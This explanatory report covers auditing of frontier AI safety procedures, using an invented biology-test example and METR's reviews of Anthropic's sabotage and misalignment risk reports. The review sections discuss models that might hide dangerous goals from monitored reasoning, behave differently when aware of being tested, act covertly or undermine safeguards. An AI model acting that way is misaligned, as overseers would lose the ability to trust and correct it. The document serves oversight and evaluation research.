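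Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the accord has no legal weight, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to.

The outside auditor's task is to assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended", according to the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Read narrowly, this is verification, and an auditor could confirm that a filter blocks every request on the company's list of dangerous requests without assessing whether the list is any good.

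The accord originally had no deadlines, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December, each company will form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The commitment on board committees is weaker. The companies "will aim" to have them meet by the same date, according to a statement quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

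The order of these deadlines is odd, because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards to audit against. The auditors also have no deadline for finishing, so a board committee could meet in January with nothing from them to discuss. The companies have known since September that they would need auditors, but four weeks is a short time to find a new one and agree on a contract, so many will probably turn to firms they already know.

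Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter requirements for auditors could bring it business. But under the accord's short text, an auditor need only be external and independent, and each company decides who qualifies.

### Evaluators who work inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with much the same access as an employee. Schiff called independent monitors within AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, included evaluators with "employee-like access" in an outline for legislation on 30 November, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026). Anthropic already has such an arrangement with Accenture,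 a large consulting firm.

Someone who works at the company every day could attend the meeting where staff choose the 70% threshold and object before anyone builds a procedure around it. A yearly auditor might not hear about the choice until eleven months later, or might never hear about it.

The main danger is that the evaluator gradually starts to think like the developer's staff. Despite its name, the arrangement is closest to the integrated form in IEEE 1012, which has only a conditional rating for technical independence. The integrated form has the top rating for financial independence, but this arrangement would not merit it if the developer's managers controlled the evaluator's budget. A developer could rotate evaluators every year or two, though each new one would need time to learn the system.

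Accenture also helps its clients use Claude, Anthropic's model, so it has more than an evaluation fee at stake. In an open letter, evaluators have raised the issue of commercial ties between developers and those who check them. The larger the other business, the more a critical report could cost the firm. If a firm earns $2 million from evaluating a developer and $50 million from selling services based on its models, a report that scared off customers worth a tenth of the service revenue would cost the firm $5 million, more than twice the evaluation fee. The firm could put the evaluators in a separate unit, but its top managers would still see the revenue from both businesses.

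It's unclear whether the Illinois law would rule out such a firm. The Senate's text forbids either party from having "a financial interest in the other party" but doesn't define the term. Owning shares would surely count, but selling services that depend on the developer's model might not.

The companies now generally accept outside checks and disagree with their critics mainly about the terms. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. Anthropic went further by sharing a draft federal bill with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that, under the bill, evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each large developer and its models and have to report certain imminent risks to the department within 72 hours.

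That draft would also override some state laws on outside evaluation, which could affect the audits in Illinois. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by asking a federal judge, and only for specified kinds of catastrophic risk. A company can sincerely want outside evaluators and still prefer rules that limit the consequences of a bad report.

### Who should choose and pay the auditor

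The developer chooses its own checker under most of these arrangements:

| Rule, proposal or pledge | Main question for the checker | Who chooses the checker | Who gets the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Did the developer comply with the law and its own framework? | Developer | State and public, with redactions |
| EU Code, Appendix 3.5 | How dangerous is the model? | Developer | Developer and the EU's AI Office |
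| FRONTIER Act, July version, largest developers | Are the framework and the handling of risks adequate? | Developer, from licensed organisations | Regulator and developer at the same time |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Does the model meet government standards? | Government | Government |
| White House accord | Do the controls work as intended? | Developer | Board committee |

Private auditors can work for several developers and compare how each one tests for the same danger. They can also pay specialists more than a government agency usually can. The Gujarat trial supports using private auditors, because they reported more accurately once someone other than the audited company assigned and paid them. That suggests fixing how developers choose and pay auditors before replacing private auditors with officials.

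A regulator could collect a fee from each developer and appoint the auditor from a licensed list. If there are too few auditors for that, the developer could choose one for a single five-year term that it can neither cancel nor renew. In the earlier example, a harsh report would then not cost the auditor $800,000. An auditor who hoped to sell the developer something else would still have a reason to be lenient, and the developer would have to explain its systems to a new firm every five years.

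If the government controls the list, an administration could exclude its critics, and a later one could exclude anyone close to the industry. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials had distrusted the groups best suited to evaluate AI models because of the groups' ideological leanings. Many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Published criteria and a right of appeal would help, but there may be so few qualified groups that excluding two or three would do real damage.

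Government evaluators don't risk losing a client, and the government can combine their findings with secret intelligence. Someone who knows which groups are trying to make biological weapons, and where they get stuck, can better judge whether 70% is a sensible threshold. Representative Josh Gottheimer argues in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

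The government may also lack capacity. Gottheimer's bill would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release, normally within 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension. If the agency missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. This protects developers from endless delay, but if the agency had too few experts, models could be released before it finished reviewing them. Officials can also give in to pressure, as FAA managers did when they overruled their own experts at Boeing's request.

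The accord supports keeping the check in-house on the principle that every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely. There are also practical reasons to use employees, who know where the weak points are and can fix a defect the same afternoon. Each additional outsider with access to model weights or dangerous test questions could leak them. An outside audit against the published framework also gives companies more reason to keep that framework vague, a temptation that already exists under SB 53.

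These are good reasons to keep internal reviewers, especially for small changes that can't wait for an outsider. But even excellent internal reviewers give the public little reason to believe their results if the public can't see their work. In an interview with NEPM, Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing" and said it was crucial that the companies' intentions match the public interest.

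## How a review is carried out and what the developer must supply

Much of a reviewer's work is the same whether they work for the developer, an audit firm or a government. The reviewer needs criteria, the text of the procedure, the evidence behind it and a way to get defects fixed.

### Choosing a procedure and a reviewer

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) gives a sample audit plan with illustrative figures of 100 working days to review a dangerous-capability test and 80 to review incident response. Suppose a developer has sixty safety procedures and four auditors who each work 200 days a year. At 100 days per review, the auditors could complete eight reviews a year and would need seven and a half years to cover all sixty procedures.

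So the developer has to choose which procedures to have reviewed. Gomez and colleagues describe risk-based auditing, in which auditors list the ways serious harm could happen, rate each by likelihood and impact, and trace the steps that lead to it. Any step where a control should stop the harm is a candidate for review. Their sample list rates the theft of model weights at 15 and a capability test that misses a dangerous ability at 10. It also shows a recent assessment of the theft risk but none of the capability test risk, which is a reason to review the test first despite its lower rating. The 200-question biology test is a strong candidate because every release depends on it and nobody outside the testing team has examined its 70% threshold.

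Few people can judge both the statistics and the biology, so the developer appoints a statistician from internal audit to lead the review and hires an outside biologist. Both record whether they worked on the test, who manages and pays them, and what shares they own.

The biologist owns shares in the developer. For outside audits, Brundage and colleagues would bar a lead auditor from holding such shares but let other specialists take part if they disclose theirs. They would also let recent employees work on narrow technical questions when a long cooling-off period would leave too few experts. Under these rules, the biologist can stay as long as the statistician, who has no shares, writes the conclusions.

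### Fixing the criteria

No set of criteria for frontier AI is universally accepted, so reviewers have to write some of their own. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors write down their questions, measures and pass criteria before they know the results. A reviewer who knows that the model scored 66% and that the launch is next week may unconsciously choose a standard that the test meets.

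Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), auditors use management's criteria if these are adequate, and otherwise work out better ones with the board or senior management. The invented developer's only criterion is that staff follow the procedure, which would limit the review to verification. After a discussion with the board's risk committee, the reviewers settle on four:

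1. A model with a true score of 70% gets safeguards at least 95% of the time.
2. Two people who follow the text separately handle every answer in the same way.
3. The test conditions match the way customers will use the model.
4. There is evidence that 70% is the point at which help to a novice becomes meaningful.

Reviewers have to supply their own definitions if the developer doesn't provide clear ones. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes how six outsiders examined Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals.

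The 2026 review had to start by defining "severe harm" because DeepMind's argument did not. The external reviewers chose losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. If DeepMind had a different threshold in mind, the two sides were judging different claims.

Managers may also try to keep some people or data out of the review. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, auditors first try to settle this with the managers. If that fails, the head of internal audit takes it to the board.

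### Reading the text and carrying it out

The statistician and the biologist first read the procedure separately, so that neither influences the other's first impression. They then read its design rationale, the recorded reasons for its choices. They find one line about the threshold in some meeting notes, which records that two biologists thought a graduate student would score about 70%. This gives a reason for the threshold, but a student's score doesn't show how much a model with the same score would help a novice. If there were no notes and the author had left, the reviewers would have to treat the threshold as unsupported.

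Reviewers can also misunderstand what they read. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes ways to test whether people have grasped a safety argument. In a "teach-back", one person explains the argument to another, who must then correctly restate the hazards and controls. The person explaining must answer questions without just replying "The case says so". In another test, people rank the properties on which the conclusion depends most and defend any difference from the argument's own analysis. If the statistician ranks the number of questions first and the biologist ranks the link between quizzes and laboratory work first, they should find out why they differ before going on.

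Next, a new employee carries out the procedure using only the text. Eleven of the model's 200 answers stop midway because they reach a length limit, and the text has no instruction for this. She reruns those eleven with a higher limit, and five are right. Her score is therefore 137, whereas the testing team counted all eleven as wrong and got 132. Both scores are below 140, but for a slightly better model the missing instruction could determine whether it gets safeguards, so the procedure fails the second criterion.

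### Testing the assumptions

Reviewers find some defects only when they look for evidence against an assumption. One premise of DeepMind's argument was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model would need exceptional skill at hiding its actions to do so. As a counterexample, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* cites the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which one faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without any concealment.

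The biology test is based on the assumption that a model scoring below 70% cannot give a novice meaningful help. To look for a counterexample, the reviewers take an older model that scored 61% and recruit twenty novices for a harmless laboratory task. Seven of the ten who use the model succeed, compared with four of the ten who have only a search engine. Even if the model made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would appear about 18% of the time. The developer would need about 42 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level. The trial is therefore too small to support or refute the threshold, and the fourth criterion remains unmet.

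The third criterion is easier. The reviewers give the model the search tool that customers will have, and its score barely changes.

Even with written criteria, reviewers may disagree about whether a procedure meets them. For *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), two analysts separately judged most of the evaluations against each criterion and wrote down their reasons. A group of three then discussed the disagreements and settled a few by majority vote. A vote can hide a good objection, so the reviewers' report should include the minority's reasons.

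### Findings, replies and disputes

The Institute of Internal Auditors' *Two-way Mapping* (2024), a guide to its revised standards, describes an audit as an assessment of the differences between existing conditions and a set of criteria. A finding should therefore state both. The table below adapts the sample finding from Gomez and colleagues to the biology test:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rating | High |
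| Criterion | A model with a true score of 70% gets safeguards at least 95% of the time |
| Defect | There is no rule for close results, so such a model escapes the safeguards about 47% of the time |
| Possible harm | The public gets an unprotected model that can help a novice make a biological weapon |
| Recommendation | Add safeguards at 127 or more right answers out of 200 |
| Until then | Add safeguards to every new model |
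| Owner | Head of testing |
| Reply due | Within ten business days |

The head of testing agrees there is a defect but disputes the recommendation. With the line at 127, a model with a true score of 60% would get unnecessary safeguards about 17% of the time, compared with less than 1% now. She proposes asking 400 more questions whenever the first score is between 127 and 139, and adding safeguards if the combined score is at least 398 out of 600. At 398, the top of the 95% interval again reaches 70%.

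The reviewers check her figures. A model with a true score of exactly 70% would go without the safeguards at most about 4% of the time, which meets the criterion. A model with a true score of 60% would get unnecessary safeguards less than 1% of the time. Her solution requires writing 400 more questions, but it is better than the reviewers' own, and they accept it. She also agrees to add a rule for answers that stop midway.

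The dispute over the threshold is harder to settle. The reviewers write that the evidence does not support 70%, and the head of testing replies that any other number would be just as arbitrary. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' standards, the two sides must try to reach an understanding, but the auditors need not change a result without a valid reason. Both sides can explain their positions in the final report. Brundage and colleagues propose letting the company correct factual errors and add evidence at set points. Unresolved disputes would go to a process such as arbitration while the rest of the audit continued.

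Someone still has to decide what the developer does in the meantime. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends making a senior employee formally accountable for the company's response and taking serious or unresolved concerns to the board or a similar body. The head of testing should not be able to accept the risk herself, because she is responsible for the procedure. In the invented case, the board's risk committee keeps the threshold for six months, pays for the larger trial and records that it has accepted the risk until the results arrive.

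### Confirming the fix and deciding when to look again

The reviewers should test a reported fix before closing the finding. They give the revised text to another newcomer, along with invented first scores of 126, 127, 139 and 140 and combined scores of 397 and 398. The newcomer should add safeguards at 140 and 398, ask more questions at 127 and 139, and do neither at 126 and 397. If all six decisions are right, and the newcomer handles the unfinished answers as the new rule requires, the reviewers can close both findings.

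The testing team then applies the new procedure to the model waiting for release. The model answers 137 of the first 200 questions correctly, so staff ask 400 more, and it answers 268 of those correctly. Its total is 405 out of 600, and it gets safeguards it would not have had under the old procedure.

The approval covers only this version of the procedure. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which a conclusion depends, and to withdraw or downgrade the conclusion if those conditions no longer hold. For the biology test, a change to the questions, the marking or the threshold could prompt a new review, as could a model with new tools or the results of the laboratory trial. The EU Code also treats a serious incident or near miss with a similar model as a possible reason to reassess a safety framework, so an event at another company could count. If none of these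 happens, the developer could repeat the review after twelve months. The developer should also list changes that don't need a new review, such as spelling corrections.

### Staffing an internal audit unit

Gomez and colleagues compare three ways to staff an internal audit unit:

- **In-house:** The company employs the auditors. They know its systems and can follow up on findings for years, and sensitive information stays inside. But outsiders may doubt their independence, and few people know both AI and auditing.
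- **Shared:** The company employs a head of internal audit, who plans the work and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. This adds expertise and credibility, but both sides must agree on who is responsible for each finding and who may see what.
- **Outsourced:** An outside firm supplies most or all of the auditors. It can start quickly and compare the company with others, but it needs more sensitive information, knows less about daily practice and may also sell the company consulting.

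Gomez and colleagues favour keeping a head of internal audit who can call on outsiders, because this gives the company the most flexibility. A company can also change its arrangement as it grows. The British online bank Monzo moved from an outsourced unit to a shared one and then to a largely in-house one between 2018 and 2024.

They rate independence concerns as low for both the shared and outsourced forms if the company governs them well. That seems optimistic for outsourcing, given how badly outside auditors in Gujarat performed when factories chose and paid them. Under all three arrangements, the unit should report to the board, though this gives less protection if a founder controls the board.

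How often to audit is also a compromise. High-risk areas in other industries are typically audited every year, but Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between yearly audits. Quarterly audits would keep the findings current but take a lot of the safety staff's time. A quick review of one urgent problem takes six to eight weeks and gives less certainty. Automated checks can run continuously, but someone has to build and test them.

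Audits of a model's abilities go out of date fastest, while how a board makes decisions changes slowly. The invented developer could therefore review the reasons for its threshold once a year and have software confirm at every release that staff tested the version customers will get. Updating the audit plan takes far fewer resources than doing more audits, since it mainly requires the head of audit's time. Gomez and colleagues regard a yearly plan with periodic updates as the minimum for a frontier developer.

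### What internal auditors need to see

Gomez and colleagues divide the information that auditors need into four kinds, each of which would reveal different things about the biology test:

- **Structural information** covers who is responsible for what, and includes organisation charts and board minutes. It would show who can approve a release, but not whether the test works.
- **Procedural information** covers how the work should happen. The text of the test would be enough to reveal that there is no rule for close results.
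- **Operational information** covers what people actually do, and includes interviews and incident records. A tester might explain that the team always counts unfinished answers as wrong.
- **Technical information** includes raw results, system logs and the model itself. Auditors need it to find out how many unfinished answers were really right.

Leaks of technical information are generally riskier than leaks of structural information. Leaked board minutes could embarrass the company, while stolen model weights could cause a catastrophe. But an auditor who sees only policies and procedures can judge only how a control is meant to work.

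A developer can reduce this conflict without refusing access. General auditors could read policies on ordinary company computers, while a few technical specialists examine sensitive material in a "clean room", an isolated environment from which they cannot copy anything. The developer can also limit the time and number of queries, as OpenAI did when it let Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, inspect two models' private reasoning. If the company still withholds something important, the auditors should offer only limited assurance and explain what they could not check.

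### Levels of assurance for outside audits

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence to place in an outside audit. Their cost estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor can conclude | What the auditor may miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, some documents, key staff | There are no glaring problems in one system, if the company's statements are true | Differences between documents and practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
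| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, decision records, staff from several departments | Test results hold up, and staff followed the rules in the areas examined | Problems in other areas, hidden training runs | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Serious gaps and most kinds of concealment are unlikely | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
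| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections by several teams | The company is complying, even if it has tried to cheat | Entirely new ways to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

At AAL-1, an outside laboratory could test the model with its own biology questions and report that it found no evidence of dangerous ability. It might never learn that the developer had run the 200-question test four times and reported the lowest score. At AAL-2, auditors could repeat the test, confirm that the developer released the model it had tested, and perhaps notice the extra runs in a sample of logs. AAL-3 auditors would expect to see every run, and AAL-4 auditors would look for runs that the developer had deliberately hidden.

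Even an AAL-4 audit might not settle whether 70% is the right threshold. Greater access mainly helps auditors establish facts and detect deception, but the threshold also depends on how much risk is acceptable.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels, AAL-3 and AAL-4, were not yet feasible, but thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if large investments began soon. They don't consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance by itself, no matter how much its staff can see.

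### What the developer owes the reviewer

Appendix 3.4 of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* sets out what developers that sign it must give the teams that evaluate their models. Appendix 3.5 extends this to outside evaluators. People who review procedures need most of the same things:

- **Current version and change history:** Reviewers need the procedure with its version number, date and a record of how and why it changed. The Code requires such a record for safety frameworks. For the biology test, it would reveal whether somebody had raised the threshold from 65% a week before a launch.
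- **Raw results:** Reviewers need every answer from every run. They could not have found the unfinished answers from the 66% score alone. The Code also mentions test sets, past results and relevant training data.
- **Staff to interview:** The author can explain the choices, and the people who run the test can explain what they really do. Charnock and colleagues recommend the same access that employees have when they do similar risk assessments.
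- **Model access:** This includes, where appropriate, the version with the fewest safeguards and technical details such as the model's internal activity.
- **Time:** The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. This covers designing or adapting a test, fixing errors in it, running it and analysing the results.
- **Computing power and engineers:** The budget must allow long tests, parallel runs and repeats. Engineers should help find software errors and refusals that make a model look less capable than it is.
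- **A written answer to the findings:** The two appendices do not require one. Charnock and colleagues want developers to publish which recommendations they will adopt, a plan for doing so and regular reports on progress.

The Code also sets standards for evaluators. Suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate, having developed a published and widely used test, or three years of work in the field. Developers must not store or analyse outside evaluators' questions and the model's answers without permission. Otherwise they could train the next model on the questions, and its higher score would mean little.

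A developer may have a good reason to refuse a request, for example if the material contains instructions for making a weapon. Charnock and colleagues would have the developer explain the refusal to the evaluator. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion from a refusal that lacks adequate justification.

### Cost and delay

The six reviewers of DeepMind's argument each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly 80 days in total. This is close to the 100 days in the sample audit plan, although the plan is only an illustration and the reviewers had little contact with the company. If a reviewer costs $1,500 a day, 80 to 100 days would cost $120,000 to $150,000. The developer's staff also have to answer questions and find documents. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard contracts and a named person to coordinate the work, both of which would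 save time.

For a developer that releases a model every two months, 20 business days is nearly half the time between releases. But reviewers can do most of the review before the next model is ready, because they don't need the model to examine the threshold, the statistics or the clarity of the text. Only the logs and the score have to wait until launch week, and someone could check those in a day or two. Delays are more likely if the developer calls in the reviewers only after announcing a release date.

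### Changes that cannot wait

The 2026 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the other agencies lets banks use a model before validation when the need is urgent, but it sets no deadline for finishing the validation. A temporary exception could therefore last for years.

Suppose that on the Friday before a later launch, the testing team discovers that 20 of its 200 questions have leaked online. The new model answered 130 of the 200 correctly, a score that would require testing it on 400 more questions. It answered 18 of the leaked questions correctly, perhaps because it had seen them in training. Without them, its score is 112 out of 180, or 62%, and the top of the 95% interval is just over 69%. If the team removes the leaked questions, the model needs neither more testing nor safeguards.

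The change may well be correct, but the people making it are under pressure to launch, and it removes the obstacle. If changes that weaken a safeguard have to wait for a review, the team could follow the old rule and ask the 400 extra questions over the weekend. Or it could launch on time with the safeguards on and remove them later if a reviewer agrees that the model doesn't need them.

This approach would not work for every procedure. During a cyberattack, staff may have to switch off a faulty monitoring tool because it is giving the attacker access, although this also removes a protection. In such cases, the developer could let a named manager outside the team approve the change for 72 hours, with a limit on what the affected systems may do. After that, the team would have to restore the old control or install a safe replacement unless an independent reviewer approved the change.

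The developer should also count its exceptions to the ordinary review. If four of the last six releases needed one, either the review is too slow or managers are calling too many releases urgent.

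## How AI companies' safety reports have been reviewed in practice

AI companies rarely publish reviews of individual safety procedures. Most published reviews are of risk reports, in which a company uses the results of its procedures to argue that its models are safe enough. A reviewer of such a report from the invented developer would read that the model scored 66% and that managers found this reassuring, but would have to ask for the questions, the answers and the reason for the 70% threshold. Anthropic's risk reports have the fullest public record of such reviews.

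### Anthropic's rules for its own reports

Anthropic's current policy provides for both employees and outsiders to criticise its Risk Reports. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can now demand an outside audit of the reports. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* noted that the trust had not yet asked for one.

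Anthropic's promise of outside review was vague when it was introduced in version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026. The company promised only to "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive public review. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called that version a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change it at any time. Anthropic has since changed the policy repeatedly.

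Two of the changes concerned thresholds. According to The Next Web, the threshold for novel weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 report that its models may give such people significant help but do not meet the new threshold.

Someone who checked only for compliance with the policy would find nothing wrong here, because staff applied the wording in force. A validator would ask whether the new wording sets a better threshold than the old one. That question matters more because the change of wording may have decided the result.

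The August report's chapter on misalignment also includes a review by Anthropic's own model, Claude. Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment, so its review is at best like an author checking their own work. The Next Web reports that Claude read about an incident that Anthropic removed from the public version, so readers cannot tell whether Claude judged the incident sensibly.

### The pilot report of 2025

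*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025, was a trial version of the reports the company now writes regularly. It assessed "sabotage risk", the risk that a model acts on its own against its developer's wishes and so contributes significantly to a later catastrophe. The four authors looked mainly at Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's most capable model when they started writing, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

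No release depended on this conclusion. Anthropic (2025) explained in the report that Opus 4 had not reached the capability threshold at which the policy would require such an argument. The exercise was a fair trial of the method, but it provides little evidence of how the reviewers would have coped if a launch had depended on their answer.

Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, from Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team, wrote the internal review. They could read everything the company cut from the public version. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team checked the facts and analyzed many of the results itself. It objected to some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

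In its announcement, Anthropic lists the authors and internal reviewers separately but does not say whether they have the same manager. The check is therefore at least I1 and possibly I2 on the carmakers' scale.

METR did the outside review. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail. It began on 20 August, when Anthropic shared a draft with a small group of METR's staff, and ended in late October after several rounds of revision on both sides. Besides the full report, the group received:

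- the internal team's draft review
- samples of data from earlier tests of the model's behaviour
- the evidence behind Anthropic's decision that Opus 4 was below the capability threshold
- written answers to questions, and calls with staff

Seeing the internal review early probably saved METR time, but it also primed the second check, as happened with most second checks in the children's hospital. Anthropic could have withheld the internal review until METR had written its own first list of problems.

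METR sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions that METR's judgment would depend on. One was that nobody had trained the model in a way that would hide a relevant ability. Anthropic had to state whether it could confirm each assumption and briefly explain why.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and staff read it for signs of trouble. Training that penalises what the model writes there can make the reasoning less informative. In one of its answers, Anthropic said that its training had put negligible pressure of this kind on the model. When METR asked for details, Anthropic's staff investigated and found evidence that the pressure may not have been negligible. They then revised parts of the report.

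The company had a mistaken or at least overconfident belief about its own work, though nobody seems to have been hiding anything. It checked again because someone asked for the evidence. This supports outside review more strongly than most of the formal findings do, because rereading the report would probably not have exposed the mistake.

Other answers were harder to check. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models. It got permission to interview employees who had not seen the company's checklist answers, but had interviewed only one by the time it published. That employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers. If one relevant employee in ten knew that an answer was wrong, interviewing one at random would have only a 10% chance of reaching one of them, and METR would need 22 interviews for a 90%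 chance. Much of the review therefore depends on the company's statements being true, as an AAL-1 audit does.

### Where METR disagreed in 2025

METR rated each major claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was rigorous, and whether METR agreed. It then graded its objections as minor if they were very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion, significant if they added real uncertainty without affecting that conclusion, and critical if they were likely to affect it.

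METR found no critical issues in its final review and three significant ones. It thought Anthropic had been too confident that a model with dangerous goals would reveal them in its written reasoning, and had underestimated how far a model's awareness of being tested could distort the tests. Anthropic had also not explained how it judged the difficulty of the harmful actions involved in some of the report's nine routes to catastrophe.

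In one of its minor objections, METR wanted Anthropic to identify the critical evidence, meaning evidence that would change the conclusion if it turned out to be wrong. Doing this would improve almost any safety document. The invented developer's list would include the score of 66% and the assumption that a quiz measures practical help, and a reviewer with little time could go straight to those two.

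An earlier draft of the review listed 23 issues with Anthropic's report, six of them significant. The published version lists 12, some of them new. It omits at least 12 of the original issues, many because Anthropic had revised the report.

Bowman and colleagues write that the drafting and reviews led them to revise their account of the threats substantially, and supported changes to training meant to make the reasoning of later models easier to monitor. They did not accept every criticism and thought that more discussion could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published anyway because reaching agreement on hard questions might have taken a long time. Readers could see both the report and the objections to it, which is probably more useful than a later document with the disagreements negotiated away.

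### Low risk, weak argument

METR reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 dated 11 February, then a revised version that Anthropic had sent on 3 March. It published both reviews with a list of the differences between them, so readers could see what the company's revisions had achieved. METR (2026) also used its own measurements of the length of task the model could complete, and early results from tests it had not released. This made it more technically independent than a reviewer with only the company's evidence.

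METR was more critical in May. In a chapter of its February Risk Report, Anthropic had argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic planned changes to the public version in response, and METR (2026) promised a further review if the final wording differed in ways that affected its opinion.

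The August 2026 Risk Report has a longer argument about misalignment than the pilot. Anthropic set out eight main claims, including that its models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably prevent some of the resulting harm. It also listed ways it might be wrong, such as models being more capable of covert action, or more aware of being tested, than the company believes.

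Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they had much less information than METR's reviewers in 2025, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after hearing Anthropic's comments and kept all its conclusions.

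The reviewers' best guess was that catastrophic risk from misalignment was indeed low as of July. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

These two judgments are compatible, because a conclusion can be true even if the argument for it is poor. The reviewers agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training.

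Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing it (a 1% chance), dangerous goals in that model (10%) and a failure of the safeguards (50%). If each figure already allows for the ones before it, the risk is

0.01 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.0005,

or 1 in 2,000. A reviewer might trust the 1% and consider the other two figures little better than guesses. Even if both were really 100%, the risk could not exceed 1%, so she can agree that it is fairly low. Now suppose that the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough. The same calculation gives 0.025, or 1 in 40, and almost everything depends on the two figures she doesn't trust.

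METR's agreement in 2025 had a similar basis. METR found Anthropic's evidence on alignment less convincing than the company did, but was reassured by Opus 4's limited abilities and by experience with earlier models. Anthropic wrote in the 2025 report that models in the fairly near future might be able to undermine many of its tests and safeguards, which could require a substantial redesign. A year later, outside reviewers still did not think the company could show that its models were safe for any reason other than their limited abilities. This is more worrying than a headline about low risk suggests, because the argument from limited abilities gets weaker with every release.

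A reviewer could reach the same split verdict on the invented biology test. She might be fairly sure that the model that scored 66% is harmless, because it gave useless advice in a laboratory trial, but still reject the 200-question test as a way to tell whether a model is harmless. If the developer recorded only her judgment of the model, it would go on using the test for a model that gives much better advice.

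METR returned to automated research in November with much more access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that catastrophic risk was low, this time from the models that existed on 15 July, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This matters even if nobody was in danger, because the threshold is supposed to give a company time to prepare, and recognising the crossing a few months late can use up much of that time.

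### What the public versions leave out

Anthropic cut relatively little from the 2025 pilot report. It asked METR to comment on the cuts, including whether Anthropic's stated reasons were good and whether anything missing affected METR's disagreements. METR found the cuts reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned how Opus 4 compared with the model before it and with Opus 4.1. Anthropic added a summary of that removed material on METR's recommendation.

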